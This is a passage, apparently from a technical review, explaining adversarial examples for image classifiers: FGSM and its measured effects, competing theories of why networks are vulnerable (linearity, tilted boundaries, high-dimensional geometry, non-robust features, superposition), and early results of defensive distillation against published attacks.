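Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, use this form with either a random class or the class that the network considers least likely. They chose an unlikely class because ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

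### Exact for logistic regression, approximate elsewhere

Logistic regression is the two-class linear classifier of the worked example, with a constant $b$ added to the score. If the correct label $y$ is either 1 or −1, its loss is

$$J = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

The loss depends on the image only through $y(w \cdot x + b)$, the amount by which the score favours the correct class, and it rises as that amount falls. The change that lowers this amount most therefore raises the loss most. The input gradient is always a positive multiple of $-yw$, so its signs match those of the worst change, and FGSM finds the highest loss within the budget. This holds even though the logarithm makes the loss curved, because the curvature never changes the gradient's direction.

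When this attack fails on a linear classifier, the failure proves that the classifier is robust at that input. The worst change lowers $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $y(w \cdot x + b)$ starts out larger than that, no change within the budget can alter the answer. The classifier in the example has a score of 2 and absolute weights that sum to 39.2, so it is robust at that image for any $\epsilon$ below 0.051. Deep networks are much harder to certify because nobody can read the worst change directly from their weights.

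Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of the digits that FGSM had altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$. The worst change is the same pattern of pluses and minuses for every 3, and the opposite pattern for every 7. The researchers note that a person would not readily connect the pattern with either digit.

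FGSM is inexact even for a linear model if there are ten classes. The gradient of the loss mixes the weights of all the classes in proportion to their probabilities, so its signs may not be the best ones for reaching any particular wrong class. An exact test is still easy, because the attacker can try one change for each wrong class, which means nine changes for digits. To find each change, the attacker subtracts the correct class's weights from the wrong class's weights and uses the signs of the differences.

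In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes. FGSM measures them once, at the original image, and takes the whole step. If the loss curves along the way, some pixels end up changing in a direction that no longer raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues say the method works only to the extent that the slopes at the original image predict how the network behaves near it. They consider it a relatively ineffective way to find the highest loss and strongly discourage its use, both for attacks and for building defences.

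### What a single step achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on three ten-class classifiers: a linear softmax classifier, a maxout network with hidden layers, and a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. "Confidence" is the average probability that a model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate | Confidence |
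|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should cope with it because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. They had also rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 on those images is a fifth of the typical variation in a pixel value, not a tenth of the full range.

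The maxout network's lower error rate does not show that it was more robust than the softmax classifier. Without clipping, an FGSM change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ has an $L_2$ length of 7 on an MNIST digit. The slower search of 2013 had reduced the accuracy of other deep MNIST networks to zero using changes with an average length below 2. The single FGSM step probably missed adversarial examples within the same budget for many of the digits that the maxout network still classified correctly.

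The best-known result comes from a figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet pictures, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an FGSM change with $\epsilon = 0.007$, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The figure also shows the pattern of changes by itself, much amplified. GoogLeNet labelled that pattern "nematode" with only 8.2 per cent confidence, so the attack did not work by adding a faint picture of a gibbon.

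The paper gives no error rate for ImageNet as a whole, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* does. FGSM raised the error rate of Inception v3, a later network in the same family, from about 22 per cent on unaltered pictures to about 63 to 69 per cent for budgets between 2 and 32 of the 256 levels. Increasing the budget 16-fold therefore made little difference. Kurakin and colleagues found the same plateau in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest budgets, stayed at about that level up to 32, and dropped to nearly zero only at 128, when even people found the pictures hard to recognise.

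The plateau suggests that a straight line approximates the loss well for the first level or two and poorly after that. If the loss kept rising in a straight line, doubling the budget would double the rise, and more and more images would cross the boundary. FGSM always uses its whole budget in the direction it picked at the start, so a larger budget may carry the image past the point where that direction was useful. Taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes at each one avoids this but requires more computation.

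### Broad regions instead of fine pockets

The linear view does not fit the 2013 comparison of adversarial examples with the rational numbers. Under the linear view, any change whose signs agree well enough with the slopes should raise the loss, and a large enough change should flip the model's answer and keep it flipped.

To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network with ordinary training. The curves consisted of visibly straight pieces. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original, and outside this band the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$. The plot covers only one image, but it agrees with Tabacof and Valle's later finding that adversarial images lie in regions of some size. Goodfellow and colleagues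 also found that rotating an image's vector of pixel values slightly towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples, so the exact formula of FGSM is not essential.

A linear score also keeps growing with distance, so a linear model should give its most confident answers on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their MNIST models on 10,000 arrays of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error 98.35 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent, and the linear softmax classifier made it 59.8 per cent of the time. These arrays are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because about half of their values are negative, which puts them far from any valid image, but the test shows that a network can be very confident on inputs unlike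 those it was trained on.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Overfitting does not easily explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, or why the two networks often give the same wrong answer. If each network had its own accidental flaws, both should be rare. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Training on different samples of digits gives roughly the same weights, for the same reason that the networks work on new digits. A change to an image that lines up with one network's weights will then line up fairly well with another's.

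The worked example shows how much alignment this takes. Suppose a second classifier also has 784 weights of size 0.05 and gives the image a score of 2, but its weights have the same signs as the first's at only 80 per cent of the pixels. The change made for the first classifier lowers the second's score at those pixels and raises it at the rest. The score falls by 2.35 overall, which is enough to fool the second classifier too. At 70 per cent agreement the score falls by only 1.57 and the attack fails to transfer, but doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.2 doubles the fall to 3.14 and the attack succeeds. Enlarging the changes had also made them transfer much better in the 2013 experiments.

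Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network. For the examples that fooled the maxout network, they counted how often each shallow model gave the same wrong digit.

| Shallow model | Same wrong digit, all examples that fooled maxout | Same wrong digit, when both models erred |
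|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the rate of transfer, which was about 65 per cent for the softmax classifier and about 29 per cent for the RBF network. The deep network thus shared many more of its mistakes with the linear model than with the non-linear one, as the linear explanation predicts.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret because they have no proper baseline. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree 11 per cent of the time, but models may also agree because some digits look alike. Two that misread a 4, for example, may well both call it a 9. The RBF network's 54.3 per cent is also awkward for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the network agreed with the softmax classifier at a similar rate, 53.6 per cent, and conclude that it must have a strong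 linear component of its own, but resemblance between digits would explain both figures just as well. The gap between 84.6 and 54.3 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, and Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes.

### Ensembles, generative models and RBF networks

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove most of them. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random starting weights and combined their answers. FGSM examples made for the whole ensemble, again with $\epsilon = 0.25$, caused an error rate of 91.1 per cent, slightly above the 89.4 per cent for a single network. Even examples made for only one of the twelve caused an error rate of 87.9 per cent in the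 ensemble. The twelve networks shared one design and one training set, so the test does not show whether an ensemble of very different models would do better, but it does rule out random initialisation as the main cause.

Another hypothesis was that classifiers fail because they learn only to tell classes apart, not what a real digit looks like. A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it might detect that an altered digit is unusual. Few generative models of the time were suitable for testing this, because most needed a separate classifier, which might have caused any failure. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine could classify digits by itself, with an error rate of 0.88 per cent, and an attacker could compute gradients through it. FGSM raised its error rate to 97.5 per cent. Being generative is therefore not enough to make a model robust, though Goodfellow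 and colleagues concede that some other kind of generative training might still help.

RBF networks behaved differently. For a single class, the output is

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x - \mu)^\top \beta \, (x - \mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a template image and the matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent more negative as $x$ moves away from the template. The output is high only near $\mu$ and falls towards zero everywhere else, whereas a linear score goes on rising. In the test with random noise, the RBF network never gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

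FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ still made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4 per cent of the digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. Confidence can fall this low because the outputs for the ten digits do not have to add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when fooled. The altered digits are still adversarial examples by the usual definition, since the network mislabels them. A system that refused to answer at low confidence would have caught most of them, but the experiment did not include attacks designed to produce wrong answers with high confidence. FGSM also assumes that the loss is nearly linear, so it is a poor test of an RBF network, which was chosen because it is nonlinear.

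The RBF network was impractical because it recognises a digit only if the digit closely matches a template, so it handles ordinary variation in handwriting badly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions and other models with quadratic units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training images. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool, and hoped that better training methods would eventually make more non-linear models usable.

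### Built for speed

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image, far less work than the repeated optimisation of 2013. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change. It moves nearly every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, including pixels that barely affect the answer, even when a much smaller change would have worked. An attacker can try smaller values of $\epsilon$ and keep the smallest that succeeds, but this only shrinks the change without altering its direction.

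FGSM is fast, but it changes images more than necessary. DeepFool, a later attack, repeatedly approximates the network's boundaries as flat and moves the image to the nearest one. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool's changes were five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten times smaller on ImageNet. Using FGSM to measure how far images lie from the boundary would therefore greatly overestimate the distance.

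Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which meant making new ones continually as the weights changed. The 2013 search was too slow for that, but FGSM was fast enough for them to run the first extensive experiments of this kind. The method is still used because it requires little computation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes it as a simple attack that takes little time because it calculates one gradient, and uses projected gradient descent for stronger adversarial examples.

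## Rival explanations of adversarial examples, 2016 to 2026

According to the linear explanation of 2014, tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the score is also a sum over the same pixels. If an image has ten times as many pixels, with weights and brightness values of the same typical sizes, an attacker can shift the score ten times as far. But the score is also about ten times as large, so the change needed at each pixel stays the same.

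They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7 per cent of the digits. The changes needed to fool them on 99 per cent of the digits had an $L_2$ length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

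Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. An attacker who follows its gradient must turn a black right half grey to reach the boundary and white to get a confident answer, and by then a person would agree with the classifier. Linearity and thousands of input dimensions are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

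### A boundary tilted close to the data

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. If the data are points on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left and the other on the right, a boundary that cuts the sheet at right angles separates them. A boundary that crosses the sheet along the same line but leans until it is almost parallel to the paper also separates them. Both boundaries classify every point on the sheet the same way, but the leaning one passes just above or below all of them.

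Suppose the two classes sit at −1 and 1 on one axis, and every image has the value 0 on a second axis. Classifiers with the scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 10x_2$ then agree on every image. The first classifier's boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class, but the second's is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, away, so an attacker needs about a tenth of the change to fool it.

Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, but tilting the boundary can still change very few of a classifier's answers. Tanay and Griffin calculate that for normally distributed data whose variance along the second axis is a millionth of that along the first, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2 per cent of the images. Training may tilt a boundary if the second axis happens to help classify a few awkward training images. In their experiments, linear classifiers with too weak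 a penalty on large weights overfitted and had strongly tilted boundaries, while a heavy penalty reduced the tilt. They distinguish tilting that improves accuracy from tilting that does not, since a designer can remove only the second kind without losing accuracy.

The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so applying it to deep networks is an analogy. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a related account for curved data sets, in which vulnerability depends on the number of directions leading away from the data. A sheet in a room has one such direction. If handwritten digits formed a 20-dimensional surface among all 784-pixel images, there would be 764.

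### Counting linear regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise of the linear explanation on deep networks. They found every point where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one of the network's linear regions into the next. Under the strictest reading of the linear explanation, both ends should lie in one region, but the line crossed many. For ordinary networks on one of their two data sets, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit length as a line in a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

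Crossing into a new region matters little if the gradient barely changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the adversarial example, and found an average difference of more than 250 per cent. This refutes the claim that the gradient at an image describes the network well over that whole distance.

FGSM can work even if that claim is false. The attack uses only the signs of the slopes, and it needs the loss to be higher at the end of the step, whether or not it rises in a straight line. If every slope grew by 250 per cent from its starting value, FGSM would still move every pixel in the right direction. The attack's success was therefore weaker evidence for the explanation than many researchers thought. The arithmetic for truly linear classifiers still holds, since it does not depend on how deep networks behave.

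Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance than ordinary ones. This contrasts with the earlier hope of Goodfellow and colleagues that more non-linear models would resist attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer regions causes the robustness or results from it.

### Mistakes on a high-dimensional sphere

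Another group of explanations makes no claim about how networks compute. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argued that in many dimensions almost every point lies close to a mistake, even when mistakes are very rare. Their classifier had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions.

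A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it with many small gradient steps, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so its true class stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. It found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

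The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from everything else is a single round cap at one pole. On an ordinary globe such a cap would begin 78 degrees from the equator. In 500 dimensions it begins only 6 degrees from the equator, where most points are. If $\mu$ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

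$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $\mu$ of a normal distribution beyond it. For errors of 1 per cent in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. Cutting the errors to one in a million only raises it to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit.

On this data set, the only way to push adversarial examples much further away is to make far fewer mistakes. A network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) separated them almost perfectly with a modest amount of data by linking points that are close together. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one, so linking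 points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 connects the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does not carry over to MNIST. They constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits but lies at an average $L_2$ distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had its errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone does not force errors to be that close.

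### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified or within an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different answer, with a probability of at least

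$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the class is itself uniform, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97 per cent of its images. That change is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 28 for a 784-pixel digit.

The formula's guarantee depends on $U$, and nobody knows its value for photographs. Suppose each pixel in a class stays within half of the brightness range but is otherwise random. For 784 pixels, $U$ is then $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. The formula gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 9.3, a third of the cube's diagonal, but at 9.5 it covers practically every image. Real digits are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

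The theorem also counts any change of answer as adversarial, even if the picture's true class has changed too. At a distance of 9.3, a digit could well have become a different digit. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates such results from those that count an answer as wrong only if it disagrees with the true label. The guarantee is even weaker for the $L_\infty$ budgets that most experiments use, where it is often vacuous.

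Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the best achievable robustness grows in exact proportion to the image, much as Tanay and Griffin had found for one kind of classifier. They also compared enlarged digits of 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the current weights). They attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and did not conclude that more pixels make a problem harder. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget.

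### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

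$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In the toy images of Fawzi and colleagues, the direction of the bright line is robust and the overall brightness is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the line over the brightness.

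To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the new image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

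With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified about 63 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent for ordinary training. It should have learned nothing useful from the adversarial changes if they were meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder version, each class had one fixed replacement, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". The new network still classified about 44 per cent of the test images correctly, whereas one that relied on what people see would have learned to call dogs cats and got almost every image wrong.

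Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. The new pictures should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way had substantial robust accuracy. When an ordinary network was used to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

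The feature account also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up many of the same non-robust features.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments on the paper, published in the journal Distill, along with the replies. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but they repeated the experiment with wrong labels and got the same effect. Goh also checked whether robust features had leaked into the new labels. He found that leakage explained a little of the effect when the new labels were random, but he found no sign of it when each class had a fixed replacement. Eric Wallace objected that networks also learned to classify real images after training only on another network's mistakes, or only on its labels for unrelated pictures. Learning from labels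 that look wrong is therefore not limited to adversarial examples, though this is consistent with the claim that the labels carry information people cannot see.

The sharpest disagreement came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but teach a new one nothing about real images, and showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result, having already allowed for other causes in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore overstates its findings, which support the claim that non-robust features are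 one source of adversarial examples.

### More features than dimensions

Neither side in that debate explained how a network stores its features. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

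On ordinary images the overlaps do little harm, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many, and their small effects add up as small pixel changes do in the linear explanation. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. Raising each of those by 0.1 raises the first by $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1$, though each contributes only 0.005.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each feature is rarer. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10 and 100 per cent of the time, and attacked them with changes of a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden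 unit, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In two networks they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

For real images, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features of such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, a sign of less superposition. Attacks that took many gradient steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but FGSM raised it only to 128. Since FGSM fools ordinary networks too, a large rise in active features in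 that stage cannot be necessary for an attack to work. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes the network's vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work they first posted in October 2025, used a task whose true answer anyone can recompute after an attack. The input holds evidence for each of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network passes this input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. For an attack from class $j$ to class $k$, the most effective $L_2$ change is

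$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The changes that a many-step attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. But the expression is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so an attack that follows gradients could hardly have found anything else.

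In the same task, when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer. Whether attacks transferred between networks depended on how the networks arranged their features. With independent inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised the figure to 33 per cent, and correlations that fixed the whole arrangement raised it to 98 per cent.

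Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where overlap between classes explains little about them. The two-dimensional version also classified images poorly, with 59 per cent accuracy against 89. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

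In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that an attack could easily swamp the small ones. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70. At two of the levels, ordinary networks kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack together. But the non-robust features were also the small ones, so the experiment can't show which property caused the networks to drop them. A feature 30 times smaller contributes 900 times less to the squared error, so if a network can't represent every feature, dropping the small ones adds the least error.

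### Which accounts fit together

Many of these explanations are compatible because they concern different things. Ilyas and colleagues describe the features available in the data, and the superposition papers describe how a network stores the features it learns. Tilting amounts to using non-robust features when it improves accuracy, and is closer to Nakkiran's bugs when it does not. The accuracy of about 44 per cent in the experiment with fixed wrong labels is good evidence that non-robust features matter in deep networks, but it does not show what share of adversarial examples they cause.

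Other claims conflict. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results are hard to reconcile with the linear explanation as applied to deep networks over the distances that attackers use. The spheres disprove any general claim that adversarial examples must lie away from the data, since the attack never left the sphere. Tanay and Griffin found that a stronger penalty on large weights made linear classifiers harder to fool, whereas Stevinson and colleagues warn that it can squeeze a deep network's features into fewer dimensions and so create vulnerability. Their evidence is that interference predicted the pattern of attacks better as the penalty grew, but this does not show that attacks became easier.

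None of these papers offers a defence for photographs that has withstood attacks designed against it. Ilyas and colleagues came closest with their second training set, but building it requires an adversarially trained network. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis still called adversarial training the dominant defence, alongside methods that certify robustness. Adversarial training predates all the rival accounts and requires only a way to find high-loss images near the training data, regardless of why those images exist.

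## 2015 to 2017: defensive distillation and the attacks of Carlini and Wagner

Defensive distillation trains a classifier on the probabilities that an earlier network assigned to the training images, and needs no adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that the method cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with new methods and succeeded on every image they tried.

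### Training on another network's probabilities

Engineers first used distillation to compress networks. They trained a large network, then trained a small one to reproduce its output probabilities, which contain more information than labels. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the large network may give it a probability of 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one", and the small network learns that the two digits resemble each other. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, because its aim is robustness rather than compression.

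The method also divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z(x)_l/T}}$$

The ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. Raising $T$ evens out the probabilities without changing their order. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 1$. At $T = 5$ they give 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and at $T = 100$ each class gets about a third.

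Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as $T = 100$.
2. Run every training image through this network at the same temperature, and record the probabilities as the image's new "soft" label.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at $T = 100$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

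Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting the training images too closely. An ordinary label assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class even when the digit is ambiguous, and training on such labels makes a network overconfident. They admitted that a perfectly trained second network would copy the first, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

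They also expected the high temperature to make the network less sensitive to small changes. The slope of class $i$'s probability with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_l F_i F_l \, \frac{\partial (Z_i - Z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

If the logits stay the same, a higher $T$ makes every slope smaller. Step 4 removes the division by $T$ but leaves the weights unchanged. The intuition of Papernot and colleagues was that the weights would preserve the low sensitivity, but they said this needed further analysis.

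### The attacks it resisted

Their main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. This attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, so it works in the $L_0$ norm. At each step it computes the slope of every class's output with respect to every pixel. It then looks for a pair of pixels that, when brightened together, would raise the target class's output and lower the sum of the others. For example, one pixel might have a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and a second pixel −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they give 4.5 and −5.9. The attack turns the best pair fully white and repeats. On an undefended MNIST network it produced the chosen wrong class 97.10 per cent of the time, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

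DeepFool looks for the shortest $L_2$ change that produces any wrong class. For a two-class linear classifier with score $f(x)$ and weights $w$, that change is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

which moves the image straight to the boundary. In a deep network, the attack uses the gradient of the score in place of $w$, takes the step, recalculates, and stops when the label changes, usually after fewer than three steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, warned that imprecise attacks can give a false picture of robustness. They trained one network further on FGSM examples and then tested it with both attacks. FGSM exaggerated the gain in robustness and missed an early loss that DeepFool detected.

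Papernot and colleagues tested distillation on 100 images from each of two data sets. For each image, they used the saliency attack to try to make the network assign it to each of the nine wrong classes, which came to 900 attempts per network. They stopped each attempt after changing 112 pixel values, because people had begun to misread digits with more changes than that.

| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
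|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T = 1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, $T = 5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, $T = 20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, $T = 100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At $T = 100$, only 4 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. Distillation lowered accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points on either data set. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$. It succeeded on 88.03 per cent of MNIST digits against an undefended network, and on fewer than 1.5 per cent against one distilled at $T = 100$.

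The 2015 paper conceded that other attacks might still work, but maintained that distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". It argued that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, and that it was therefore unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### Gradients that round to zero

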